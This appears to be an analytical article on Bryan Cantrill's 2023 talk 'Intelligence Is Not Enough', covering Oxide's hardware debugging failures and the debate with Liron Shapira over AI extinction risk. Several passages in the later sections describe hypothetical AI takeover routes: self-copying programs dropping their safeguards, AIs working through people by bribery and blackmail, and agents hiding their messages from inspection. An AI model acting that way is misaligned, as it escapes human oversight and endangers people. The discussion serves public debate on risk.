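# Bryan Cantrill's talk "Intelligence Is Not Enough" (Monktoberfest 2023)

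## What Cantrill said and what prompted the talk

"Intelligence Is Not Enough" is a talk by the American software engineer Bryan Cantrill against the fear that artificial intelligence will kill everyone. He gave it in October 2023 at Monktoberfest, a conference that the technology analyst firm RedMonk holds each autumn in Portland, Maine. Cantrill is co-founder and chief technology officer of Oxide Computer Company, which had spent four years designing a new computer from the circuit boards up. He described some of the times the computer failed to work, and argued that his engineers could not have fixed it with intelligence alone. They also needed resilience, teamwork and curiosity, which he thinks computer programs lack. He considers the risk of extermination negligible because he thinks a program without such qualities could not build the weapons it would need.

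The talk is available in two written forms. Cantrill posted his slides, *Intelligence is not enough* (2023), on 6 October, and they are the better text to quote. RedMonk's transcript of the recording, *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), includes the jokes and asides but has many errors, such as "Revin Russe" for the name of a New York Times reporter, presumably Kevin Roose.

### Cantrill and Oxide

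Cantrill studied computer science at Brown University and in 1996 joined Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and servers. He spent fourteen years there, according to his speaker biography at RustConf, a programming conference. His best-known work from that time is DTrace, which he wrote with Adam Leventhal and Mike Shapiro. It lets engineers watch what an operating system and its programs are doing while customers are using the machine, so they can track down faults as they happen. He then spent nearly a decade at Joyent, a cloud computing company. Much of his career has gone into debugging, which is also the subject of much of the talk.

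In 2019 Cantrill started Oxide with Steve Tuck and Jess Frazelle. The founders believed, as Cantrill wrote in *The soul of a new computer company* (2019), that engineers should design hardware and software with each other in mind. Oxide sells a whole rack, which is a cabinet of servers with the company's own network switch, backplane (the shared wiring that the servers plug into) and software, from the firmware that starts the processor to the programs that divide computing power among users. The rack is for organizations that want to run a cloud on a machine they own. Cantrill announced its general release in *The Cloud Computer* (2023) on 26 October, about three weeks after the talk.

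Hardware startups need more capital than software startups and earn thinner margins, as The Pragmatic Engineer observed after visiting Oxide. Oxide was also writing all its software from scratch, and a bug that nobody could fix might have put it out of business. The company survived and raised $100 million, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and then another $200 million, according to Intel Capital's *Oxide Closes $200M Series C to Scale On-Premises Cloud Computing*.

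### Extinction fears in 2023

In this debate, extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Most people who take it seriously have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. They expect it some time after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. By 2023 many of them were expressing their worry as P(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Cantrill dismissively calls belief in this risk "doomerism", though some believers call themselves doomers.

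The subject had reached a wide public only that year, after the success of ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The Cognitive Revolution devoted an episode to the letter, *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence will kill everyone, went much further than the letter. He wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown with no exception for governments or militaries, and said that states should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban.

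The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed a group statement on catastrophic AI risk but was uncomfortable with the alarm. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he told himself to stop signing group statements. He thought any new danger would be visible long before it arrived, although he did worry about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world. By October, an essay on Schneier on Security (2023) had divided the debate into factions, including "doomsayers" and their most prominent opponents, "reformers", who cared about harms already under way, such as racist policing and hiring software that marks down women's résumés. The end of Cantrill's talk makes clear that he sympathizes with the reformers.

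### From a podcast to Monktoberfest

Cantrill first made the case on *Oxide and Friends*, the podcast he hosts with Leventhal. The 71-minute episode, *Okay, Doomer* (26 June 2023), lists a tweet by Liron Shapira as its starting point. Shapira advocates the AI pause and recorded a long reply to the Monktoberfest talk in 2025. The hosts' summary of the episode already contains the talk's main idea, that the machines doomers imagine are extremely hard to get right. It ends with a challenge, "let's see AIs help us before we worry about our own obsolescence!"

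Over the summer, Cantrill discussed turning it into a conference talk. He wrote afterwards on social media that he had wondered whether doomerism would prove a passing fad and leave him attacking a straw man, but to his dismay it grew.

Cantrill's opening slide at Monktoberfest showed a September 2023 post by Flo Crivello, founder of the AI assistant company Lindy, which Cantrill chose as one example of many. Crivello supported a pause in AI development, which was unusual for someone who, by his own description, leaned libertarian and disliked regulation. He also shared the tastes of the "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. But he thought that AGI was very close and that intelligence was the most powerful force in the world, so building it was like handing everyone on Earth a nuclear weapon "because of vibes". He wrote that nobody had offered a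 substantial counterargument. Even if the chance of things going extremely well was above 95%, he thought a 5% chance of annihilation was far too high, and he saw no reason to rush.

### The talk

Cantrill first complains that Crivello's 5% figure comes "with zero methodology". In the spoken version, he adds that the Times reporter had also said 5%. He is also irritated that a post likening a computer program to a nuclear weapon keeps calling other people unserious. The objection to the 5% figure is a fair criticism of false precision, and it applies to many P(doom) figures. It does not show that the true figure is small, and Cantrill does not rest his case on it.

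He gives two reasons for answering at all. First, new technologies sometimes have terrible unintended consequences (another speaker had talked about Fukushima that morning). Second, the fear could do damage through the measures it would justify. He calls a real AI pause "brazenly authoritarian" and is appalled by the talk of bombing data centers.

Cantrill says that when doomers explain how a program could kill everyone, they mostly name one of three routes: getting hold of nuclear weapons, making a new bioweapon, or developing molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He sets nuclear weapons aside because serious people have worked on keeping them safe since the atomic age began. He says bioweapons are much harder to make than people suppose, and he recommends *Biohazard*, a book about the Soviet program. In July 2026 he was still dissatisfied with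 the bioweapon fear and asked on his podcast for a biologist to weigh in (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Cantrill is harsher about nanotechnology, partly because he once fell for it. In the 1990s, people were excited about "gray goo", swarms of tiny machines that would turn whatever they touched into more of themselves. He admits that he read an entire book on the subject before he noticed that nobody had built any of it. His reading list for the audience includes the dispute between K. Eric Drexler, who promoted the idea, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who thought it could not work.

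The second and third routes both require engineering, because the AI has to make something new that works under the constraints of the physical world. Cantrill's central question is whether engineering is an act of intelligence alone. He sets aside many other objections, including whether an AI would want to kill anyone, how people would fight back, what it would build with, and his daughter's point that AI has no arms or legs. He admits that he cannot speak to bioweapons or nanotechnology, but he can speak to computers, and he says that building one is "surely simpler than these domains". He reasons that if intelligence is not enough for the easier job, it will not be enough for the harder ones. The comparison is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and he is applying a lesson from his own field to two that he does not know.

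Cantrill then describes the failures: a processor and a network card that would not start, network links that came up only some of the time, a batch of boards with a wrong part on them, and data that was silently corrupted. He says any of these could have left Oxide with no product. The cause was often where one company's component met another's, and the documentation could be wrong about it. The fix was often something that "shouldn't" have worked, and in the spoken version he says that a hyper-intelligent being would never have suggested it. He credits "our resilience, our teamwork, our rigor, our optimism, our curiosity" with getting the team through. Oxide explicitly hires for such values, and he finds it comical to imagine an engineering team that hired on test scores alone.

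None of that is visible in the finished machine. Cantrill calls this hidden human effort the soul, after Tracy Kidder's *The Soul of a New Machine*, a book about a team of engineers building a computer. He says programs "do not have willpower, desire, or drive", let alone the deeper qualities. AI can therefore help engineers, but "it cannot engineer autonomously", because it cannot design, build and debug a thing without a human directing the work. So he considers the extinction risk from AGI "de minimis", or too small to bother with.

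### The argument in five steps

Cantrill does not number his steps, but the reasoning runs like this:

1. To kill all humans, an AI must make weapons. (This leaves out nuclear weapons, which already exist and which he has set aside.)
2. Making new weapons is engineering.
3. Engineering takes more than intelligence. It also takes resilience, teamwork, rigor, optimism and curiosity.
4. Computer programs lack these other qualities.
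5. So AI cannot engineer autonomously, and the risk of extinction is "de minimis".

Commentators have sometimes described the third step as a point about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people gain by doing. That term appears in neither the slides nor the transcript, and it fits only part of what Cantrill says. Several of his stories do depend on facts that no manual contained, but he credits the solutions to character. The difference matters because an AI might learn undocumented facts by running experiments, but a lack of drive or curiosity would stop it from running them.

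Cantrill states the fourth step in the present tense, and it is less clear how long he means it to hold. When he says that programs have no desire, he seems to mean all programs, including future ones. But the podcast's challenge to "see AIs help us" sounds more like a claim about the software of 2023, which later software could refute.

His most recent version leans toward the second reading. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) replied that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that Coxon had named hacked infrastructure and bioweapons without being an expert on either. He repeated that engineering takes more than intelligence, but now gave equal weight to the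 need to act in the physical world, which he had passed over in 2023. He wrote that robots "cannot do this today" and do not seem on course to do it by the feared dates. This claim is more solid than the one about willpower because anyone can check what robots can do, but it could stop being true as robots improve.

### What he concedes

Cantrill expected AI to become an important tool for engineers, though he never says that it is harmless. Oxide uses LLMs, and in December 2025 he wrote guidance for evaluating each use against the company's values. Willison links to that guidance. Cantrill has also kept looking for the human quality that LLMs lack. In April 2026 he argued that it was laziness, because work takes an LLM no effort and so nothing pushes it to keep a design small.

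Cantrill calls the dangers he does believe in "mundane". He lists racism, economic dislocation and class, old problems that AI multiplies. In his slides he cites abuse, deliberate or accidental, "by existing structures", and singles out AI that informs decisions about people's lives. He suspects that extinction is in a way the more comfortable fear, because people who expect the world to end need not do anything about the other problems. For anyone still worried, he recommends enforcing and extending the existing rules for bioweapon research, product safety and self-driving cars. He also recommends, with visible reluctance, an interview with the investor Marc Andreessen, an enthusiast for unrestrained AI, and jokes that if he does not stand up for humanity himself, the job will fall to Andreessen.

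Seven weeks later, in *What punch cards teach us about AI risk*, Cantrill (2023) gave these views a historical example. He had been reading about IBM, which rented punch-card machines to Nazi Germany, which used them to keep the records that the Holocaust required. He argues that blaming the machines excuses the people who ran them and those who supplied them for profit, and he does not conclude that anyone should have banned tabulators in the 1920s. He calls fears of AI destroying humanity on its own "worse than nonsense" because they distract from this kind of abuse, but he thinks the effective accelerationists, who refuse to acknowledge any downside, are just as wrong. The law already forbids people to obtain fissile material or make a bioweapon, he says, whether or not ChatGPT told them how.

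## Five failures in building the Oxide computer

Bring-up is the process of powering on new hardware for the first time and debugging it until it runs. Steve Tuck, Oxide's co-founder, had never seen one before the company's first server boards came off the line in Minnesota, and he expected it to take about a day. When somebody applied 54 volts and nothing smoked, he threw up his arms and cheered. His colleagues stared at him, because the job had barely begun. This story comes from Oxide and Friends' *Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2021), which the team recorded soon after solving the first of the five failures in Cantrill's talk. A second episode, *More Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2022), covers the next failure. In some ways these recordings are better evidence than the talk, because the engineers who did the work describe it while it is fresh and mention details that Cantrill left out.

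### The processor that kept restarting

When a server processor first receives power, it requests the voltages it needs to run from a separate chip, the voltage regulator, and then fetches its first instructions from a small memory chip. Oxide's engineers followed the power-on sequence that AMD, the processor's maker, had documented, but they saw no activity on the wires to the memory chip. After 1.25 seconds the processor restarted the sequence, and it kept doing so indefinitely.

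They suspected the power supply. AMD makes a device that plugs into the processor's socket and tests the supply by drawing current as a processor would, and Oxide's main supplies had passed easily. Two hardware engineers, Nathanael Huffman and Eric Aasen, took the boards to Huffman's home lab and spent a couple of weeks testing one theory after another. One theory involved a pin for resetting the machine from a keyboard, which no server has. AMD's documentation said to leave the pin unconnected, but AMD's engineers now wondered about it, so Aasen soldered a wire not much thicker than a hair to the pin underneath the socket, which made no difference. Then the two found a supply line that should have held steady at 0.9 volts but sagged by a tenth of a volt. Aasen laid a strip of copper tape across the board to carry more current. The supply was then excellent, but the processor still restarted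 as before.

Meanwhile, on the other side of the country, Rick Altherr was trying to make a working AMD reference board fail in the same way by changing it to resemble Oxide's. He removed about 40 components, and it still started. By this time the team had 136 pages of notes, and a dropped probe had damaged a board that had taken days of delicate soldering.

An AMD engineer mentioned in passing that they had heard of a support ticket about a reset loop that could occur when a message called VOTF did not arrive in time. Aasen, who had never heard of VOTF, looked it up in the specification, captured the traffic between the two chips, and saw that the regulator changed the voltage correctly but never sent the message reporting that it had finished. AMD's test device did not check for that message. Renesas, which makes the regulator, already had newer software that fixed the fault, and the processor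 came out of reset once that software was installed. Cantrill says the whole search took several weeks.

Persistence kept the team working until the hint arrived, but Aasen followed it up with ordinary intelligent work. He looked up an unfamiliar term, worked out what it implied and tested that against a measurement. He also needed a board he could probe and a contact at AMD with a good memory. In *Andreessen's Folly*, a talk at the trading firm Jane Street in late 2025, Cantrill adds that the Renesas engineer told the team they should have called much sooner. They had waited because they wanted to be sure that the mistake was not their own. Arguably, the team lost some of those weeks to rigor, one of the qualities that Cantrill credits with the rescue.

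### The resistor that was too weak

The next chip to stay in reset was the Chelsio network chip, which connects each server to the rest of the rack. As it starts, the chip reads the voltages on certain pins to determine its settings. One setting selects its clock, the steady pulse that synchronizes its circuits.

Since the chip seemed to stall when it first needed a clock, the team investigated the quality of the clock signal and found a real fault. During the parts shortage, they had designed in two alternative oscillators, intending to install whichever they could buy, but the manufacturer had installed both. Sorting that out took at least two days. They then wired in the cleanest external clock they could get, but the chip failed in the same way. Huffman traveled to Oxide's office in California for a week to help, and the chip was still in reset when he went home.

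Altherr tried his method again, this time on a working Chelsio card. On about the third change, he replaced a resistor of roughly 500 ohms with the 10,000-ohm part in Oxide's design, and the card failed just as Oxide's boards did. That took him about an hour. Colleagues at the office then fitted a 499-ohm resistor to one of their boards, and the chip started.

The resistor's job was to hold the clock-selection pin at a low voltage. Inside the chip, another resistor (a "pull-up") connected the same pin to the supply and pulled it the other way. The pin settles somewhere between the two, and a weaker external resistor, meaning one with more ohms, leaves it higher:

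pin voltage = supply voltage × external resistance ÷ (external resistance + internal resistance)

The figures below are illustrative, because neither the talk nor the podcast gives the real internal values. They are for a 3.3-volt supply and a chip that reliably reads anything below 0.8 volts as low, a typical limit. The middle column is for an unusually strong internal pull-up of 2,000 ohms (2 kΩ), and the last column is for a more ordinary one of 50 kΩ.

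| External resistor | Pin voltage, 2 kΩ pull-up | Pin voltage, 50 kΩ pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kΩ | 2.75 V | 0.55 V |
| 1 kΩ | 1.10 V | 0.06 V |
| 499 Ω | 0.66 V | 0.03 V |

With the ordinary pull-up, all of these resistors work, including the 10 kΩ part that Oxide first chose. With the strong pull-up, only the 499 Ω resistor brings the pin below the limit, and the cutoff is about 640 Ω. This explains how experienced people missed the fault even though they suspected the resistor. They had already changed it to 1 kΩ on their boards, which should have been ample according to the specification they were using.

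Altherr did not know about that change. He said that he probably wouldn't have tried the experiment if he had, and a colleague joked that he was "not tainted by our facts". This is the strongest of the five cases for Cantrill because it shows the value of teamwork and physical experiment. A single mind that held everything the team knew might well have ruled out the resistor. The answer came from a second person who worked apart from the others and was willing to take a soldering iron to a working card. But the engineers also admitted that they should have measured the voltage at the pin, which would have shown them immediately that it was too high. A more careful or more intelligent engineer might have avoided that lapse in reasoning.

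### The link that needed a second reset

Once the network chip was running, its connection to the processor sometimes came up only partly. The two exchange data over several parallel lanes, and at startup they "train" each lane by adjusting to each other's signals until data passes reliably. On some boots all the lanes trained, but on others some failed.

Most servers leave this early work to the BIOS, the firmware that computer makers buy or inherit. Oxide had replaced the BIOS with its own code, so its engineers could keep changing it and trying again. They decoded the processor's record of the training, which showed where training was failing but not why. Eventually they found that every lane trained correctly if they reset the chip a second time.

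Conventional firmware had been sending two resets for generations, probably to work around some broken device from the 1980s or 1990s. Chelsio confirmed that its network chips had had the fault for 19 years, which nobody had noticed because every other system reset the chips twice. Cantrill calls the bug grueling and says only that failures of this kind took weeks.

Control over the lowest layer of software mattered most here, and Oxide had it because of a business decision made years earlier. That decision had also exposed the fault. Cantrill does not explain what led anyone to try a second reset, the step a reader would most want to know about. It may have been a fairly natural thing to try, since he mentions at Jane Street that restarting an affected machine could make the link train. Comparing Oxide's code with the old firmware would also have suggested it.

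### The wrong part on 1,200 cards

Oxide's drives plug into small adapter cards. On a new version of the card, the slow line used for management worked but the fast line that carries data did not, so the drives were unreachable. The previous version had worked and little had changed, so the layout engineer came under suspicion. He swore that his edits were trivial.

He was right. Someone looked closely at a card and saw a wrong part. A factory worker had loaded the wrong reel into the machine that places components, which had fitted an inverter instead of an AND gate. An AND gate switches its output on only when both of its inputs are on, while an inverter reverses a single input, so the circuit could not work. The diagnosis took about 80 minutes. The repair was harder. The card's manufacturer reworked about 1,200 cards in about 96 hours, or one every five minutes.

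This problem doesn't seem to have defeated intelligence. Inspection solved it quickly, and the remaining work was labor and organization on a large scale, both of which required people who could handle the cards. Cantrill credits the manufacturer's team for that effort, and they deserve it, but they needed stamina to carry out a known fix, whereas the processor case required stamina when nobody knew whether a fix existed.

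### The corrupted software

The last failure was in software. When Oxide's engineers installed the operating system on a server over the network, some of the data arrived damaged, though this seemed to happen only occasionally. They added checksums, short codes computed from the data that reveal any change to it, and discovered that the corruption was widespread. The Oxide and Friends episode *Adventures in Data Corruption* covers the hunt with John Gallagher and Rain Paharia, two of the colleagues involved.

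The cause was a memory mapping that Oxide's software set up in early boot and never removed. Programs use their own addresses, and the operating system keeps mappings that translate these into locations in physical memory. To save time, the processor stores recently used translations in a small table. Oxide's code never used the leftover mapping again, but modern processors load data speculatively, fetching what a program might need in advance. Sometimes the processor did this through the leftover mapping, which put the old translation in the table. If a program happened to be using the same address, the core of the operating system then copied incoming network data to the wrong place.

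The engineers could see a mapping change from one moment to the next, which made no sense to them. A colleague with somewhat less expertise tentatively remarked that the addresses all looked similar, which proved to be the clue. Removing the leftover mapping ended the corruption, though Oxide and AMD still disagreed about whether a speculative load should have had such an effect. Cantrill refers to a "data corruption week" but gives no exact duration.

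Cantrill credits curiosity, which is fair, because someone had to think the odd data was worth pursuing and someone less expert had to speak up. Yet noticing that numbers resemble one another is close to what intelligence tests measure. It also required only a log from the malfunctioning machine, not physical work on the hardware.

### How far the cases support the claim

The five cases are good evidence that an engineer cannot debug a new machine just by reading about it. The chip in the resistor case did not behave as the specification suggested, and nobody outside a few firmware teams would have known to reset a network chip twice. The specification for the regulator's messages did include the message that was missing, but everyone believed the regulator was fine because they had tested it with a device that ignored that message. In each case somebody had to experiment on the real machine.

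Cantrill's remark that a hyper-intelligent being would never have suggested the fix fits only the resistor and the second reset. The fixes for the other failures were to install corrected software, replace a wrong part and delete a stale mapping, which anyone who knew the causes would have suggested.

Cantrill chose these five failures for a talk about the limits of intelligence, and he describes them as a tiny fraction of those Oxide went through. Other episodes from the same period fit that theme less well. One network link on Oxide's switch stayed dead because Intel numbered the ports from 0 in one document and from 1 in another, and an Intel engineer remembered the mismatch during a call. An early prototype board came up in a day. Oxide and Friends' *Bringing up Cosmo* calls the later work on the company's next server "amazingly smooth". The team had more experience and better debugging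 tools by then, which suggests that some of what looked like a need for endurance was a need for knowledge they didn't yet have. Every story also ends in success because Oxide survived to tell it, and the talk doesn't include equally resilient teams that ran out of money.

A harder problem is that we cannot use the cases to separate persistence from reasoning, and Oxide's hiring makes this worse. The company selects for values as well as intelligence, which Cantrill considers "useless without these shared (human!) values", and he says that many other engineering teams select for values without admitting it. This may well be sound practice, but it means that everyone in these stories was chosen for both, so we can't tell how a brilliant engineer without resilience would have done, or a resilient one of middling ability. No AI attempted any of the five problems either, and only the record of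 later systems can supply that comparison. The step from debugging circuit boards to extinction risk also needs a separate argument.

Cantrill's slide reads "Intelligence alone does not solve problems like this", and the cases support that if "alone" means without hardware to test, colleagues to consult and the will to keep going. On stage he went further and said that the team's success had "nothing to do with our collective intelligence". Aasen's reading of the regulator's messages and Altherr's method of changing a working card step by step until it broke each refute that. Cantrill partly withdrew the stronger claim in his next sentence, saying that the team had "a lot more than just intelligence". The slide's claim is the one worth defending, but it doesn't establish how much of what else the team needed was character and how much was access to the machine.

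## The argument about extinction, Shapira's reply and other reactions

Liron Shapira, whose tweet had prompted Cantrill's 2023 podcast episode, answered the Monktoberfest talk on 31 January 2025. He hosts the podcast Doom Debates, where he debates extinction risk with guests, and volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI. In the notes to his 65-minute episode, *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025), he sums up Cantrill's view as "Success isn't about intelligence; it's about teamwork, character and resilience" and adds, "I completely disagree." His summary is closer to what Cantrill said on stage than to the slides, which were worded more mildly.

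The notes list the episode's chapters but not Shapira's arguments. He explained his reasoning at length in June 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Peter Clarke, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, and in a live debate at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, which he published as *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (2026). His reasoning is relevant to nearly every step of Cantrill's argument.

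### Whether extinction takes a new weapon

Cantrill claims in his slides only that "most" extinction fears depend on his three routes. He leaves the risk from nuclear weapons to the people who guard them, but Shapira has less faith in those people. Shapira estimates that, even without AI, the chance of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age is 1% a year, which compounds to about 22% over 25 years. Whatever the right figure, Oxide's trouble with circuit boards isn't evidence of how well governments protect their missiles.

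At LessOnline, Shapira described a danger that could begin without weapons. Computer viruses have often spread further than their makers intended, and he expects some superintelligent program to start copying itself and do the same. Its successors might drop the safeguards its developers built in, and then take the resources that people need. To outlast humans, these programs would still have to keep power stations and chip factories running, which is a much larger engineering task than any Oxide took on.

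Cantrill's argument has a larger gap when it comes to people using AI as a tool. Shapira imagines a terrorist with an AI that obeys like a genie. The terrorist supplies the drive and resilience and the AI supplies the expertise, so it doesn't matter that programs lack willpower. Cantrill agrees that AI can help engineers, and building a bioweapon is a kind of engineering. He could still answer that bioweapons are very hard to make and already illegal, but those are separate arguments. All five of his steps could be true and this danger would remain. Shapira worries more about an AI that nobody controls, partly because he thinks the first few superintelligences might cooperate to stop one controlled by a terrorist.

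### Nanotechnology

A weapon also has to be possible before anyone can engineer it. Cantrill's reading list includes the debate on this issue between Drexler and Smalley, a winner of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Their main exchange appeared in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003.

Smalley had argued that a machine could not build things by placing atoms one at a time. It would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around the point of reaction, and there is no room for them. Atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and bring them together. He cited enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can work precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler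 wanted to make. If the machines were to work without water, he asked, what chemistry would they use, since pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way? Drexler thought that accurate positioning would do much of what water and enzymes do in a cell, but neither man persuaded the other.

On stage, Cantrill took Smalley's side by asking whether the chemistry was supposed to be wet or dry and mocking the idea of inventing a new branch of it. Cantrill needs his claim about character only if Drexler was right, because if Smalley was right, no mind could build these machines. Smalley also accepted that molecular machines work in water, as they do in every living thing, so his objection doesn't rule out a bioweapon.

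### Arms and legs

Cantrill set aside his daughter's remark that AI has no arms or legs, but he called the lack of them "really load-bearing" for a program whose goal is to kill everybody. The usual reply is that an AI could get people to act for it. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, opens with such a villain, which is too frail to perform a single physical act and works through persuasion, bribery and blackmail. Shapira expects future AIs to be "effectively leading a bunch of humans".

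An AI might be able to get physical work done simply by paying people to do it. Oxide did not assemble its own boards, and when 1,200 cards had the wrong part on them, the company that made them did the rework. But the search for what kept restarting the processor shows how much depends on the people doing the hands-on work. Two skilled engineers who wanted the machine to work spent weeks probing it. An AI would have to direct something harder from a distance, through hired people who must not learn what they are making. That would slow the project down and make it easier to detect, but would not make it impossible. Better robots would reduce both problems.

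Delay also matters because people would use the time. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, responds to AI 2027, a well-known forecast of a rapid AI takeover, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He objects that the forecast lets the leading AI gain enormous destructive power while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Doomsayers can't easily dismiss him, since he puts his own P(doom) at about 12%, by Shapira's recollection.

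Shapira's bioweapon scenario depends on those defenses being late. His imagined disease has a high death rate, spreads rapidly and incubates for two months, so nearly everyone has caught it before anyone falls ill. Even then he expects some survivors in bunkers, unless the AI has other attacks ready. He doesn't think the details matter much, because "intelligence is what wins wars", and he gives the example of humans and tigers. But people beat tigers with tools and knowledge pooled over many generations, which is close to what Cantrill says about teamwork. Winning a war is also much easier than finding every survivor.

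### What "intelligence" means

Cantrill and Shapira mean different things by "intelligence". When Cantrill laughs at the idea of hiring engineers by examination, he means something a test could measure. Shapira means the ability to steer events toward a chosen outcome. He compares this "cognitive work" to the physical work an engine does, and thinks we can reason about it without knowing how the system doing it is built.

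Shapira's definition of intelligence covers whatever got Oxide's processor out of reset, including the patience to keep looking and the decision to ask AMD for help, so it makes "intelligence is not enough" false by definition. The claim is plainly true under Cantrill's definition, but few doomers fear a machine that is only good at exams. According to a post on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, "intelligence" has no technical meaning precise enough for the arguments people base on it, and this dispute supports that criticism.

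It is clearer to avoid the word "intelligence" and ask whether a program could do what Oxide's engineers did. Shapira's definition can't settle that, because defining a system that is powerful at steering outcomes doesn't show that anyone can build one. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reason for doubt. It argues that developers remove the flaws that hurt an AI at its main job and leave the rest, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. An AI could therefore excel in its own field and still be very bad at conquering a planet. But the essay also acknowledges that developers may train AI in many of the skills that conquest needs, such as strategic planning, getting people to do things and controlling physical systems. They also have an obvious commercial reason to train it in debugging.

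### Whether software can persist and cooperate

Engineers need willpower because weeks of failed searching are discouraging. A program may not need it, because it doesn't get discouraged and a few lines of code can make it keep trying. The difficult part is continuing to choose worthwhile experiments after fifty have failed. Curiosity raises a similar question. A program that detects an odd number in a log and investigates it has done what the data-corruption bug required, whether or not it felt anything. Cantrill never says whether he thinks the feeling is necessary or only the behavior.

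Shapira conceded in June 2026 that AI still tended to stall and need "the next instruction from the human". A person could not tell it to make a billion dollars and leave it to work alone. He predicts a sudden change, as large as the arrival of GPT-4 or of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after which AI will pursue goals from beginning to end better than people do. He supports this prediction mainly with the surprises of the past few years. He and Cantrill therefore disagreed less about what AI could do at the time than about what would come next.

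Cantrill also said that he didn't see AI having teamwork. In the cleaner quotation in Jim Nielsen's *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"*, he asks whether anyone is talking about "super collaboration or super teamwork". By 2026 people were discussing teamwork among AIs. One of Shapira's challengers at LessOnline expected advanced AI to look like a company, with teams of agents, managers and clear responsibilities. He found this reassuring because people could read the agents' messages to each other. Shapira granted that this would be easier to inspect, but thought that a program trying to copy itself would avoid being so transparent.

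The economist Glen Weyl goes further, saying in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that corporations and democracies are already superintelligent because they can do things no person can do alone. He hopes AI will extend human cooperation, which is closer to Cantrill's outlook than to Shapira's. But if organization can make ordinary people collectively superhuman, it might do the same for programs.

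The faulty resistor gives a more exact test. Rick Altherr found it because he didn't know what his colleagues had already ruled out. A developer can easily reproduce that ignorance in software by starting a second copy of a program without the first copy's notes. It is harder to make the copies approach problems differently, because they all come from the same training and may share the same blind spots. Cantrill is right that a team is more than several clever individuals, but he gives no reason why those individuals have to be human.

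### What "de minimis" requires

Suppose someone starts with the 5% in Flo Crivello's post, hears the talk and comes away 90% sure that Cantrill's premise blocks every route to extinction. If the premise holds, the risk is zero. If it fails, the risk is still 5%. So:

remaining risk = starting risk × (1 − confidence in the premise) = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

The table gives the result for other levels of confidence, and for someone who starts from 50%.

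| Starting risk | 90% sure | 99% sure | 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

With eight billion people alive, a 0.5% risk of extinction means 40 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. To lower an estimate of 5% to one in a million, a listener would have to be 99.998% sure of the premise, and no one could be that sure on the basis of five stories from one company.

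The calculation also favors Cantrill by assuming that the premise, if true, rules out every route to extinction. If a fifth of the original 5% comes from existing weapons and people who misuse AI, the argument about engineering doesn't reduce that one percentage point, even if it is correct. At 90% confidence, the total is then 1.4%.

Casey Muratori, a game programmer who declines to give a P(doom), made the point about stakes in *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, a 2026 episode of Shapira's show. He asked whether Shapira would drive to work if there were a 0.1% chance of a crash and a crash would destroy the Earth, and Shapira said he wouldn't. A one in 200 chance is not far-fetched, and people often insure against less likely things. This is a reply to the objection that a large enough harm makes any chance look intolerable, however far-fetched.

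Cantrill's best answer would be, correctly, that if the 5% has no methodology, neither does the 0.5%. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another forum essay, accepts that such estimates depend largely on prior beliefs and that the arguments for high risk have little empirical support, though it adds that this doesn't make them wrong.

Shapira defends giving such probabilities by noting that some forecasters do well at betting on events that have never happened. His own figure is 50% by 2050, but it covers any future that contains less of value than the present, which is broader than extinction. He explains the figure partly as a way to show how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01%. That doesn't justify 50%, since 1% is already a hundred times their figure. Cantrill's "de minimis" is also an estimate, and he gives no more method for it than Crivello did for 5%. A risk of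 0.5% would not be negligible, and the talk gives no grounds for a figure thousands of times smaller than that.

### The quarrel over a pause

The longest chapter of Shapira's 2025 episode covers regulation and authoritarianism and lasts almost fifteen minutes, while the discussion of Oxide's engineering lasts about ten. Cantrill had called the pause authoritarian. He had also said that restricting what a computer program may do violates what many people see as natural rights and is one step from violence. He paraphrased the other side as saying, "Yes, we should bomb their data centers."

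In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce his worldwide shutdown by making an international agreement, caping the computing power anyone may use and tracking every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips on which developers train AI). If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of GPUs, he wanted governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt. "Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike," he wrote. Cantrill's version leaves out the agreement and makes a last resort sound like the plan, but Yudkowsky did propose using force. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, objects that this would doom people for real to avoid a theoretical doom.

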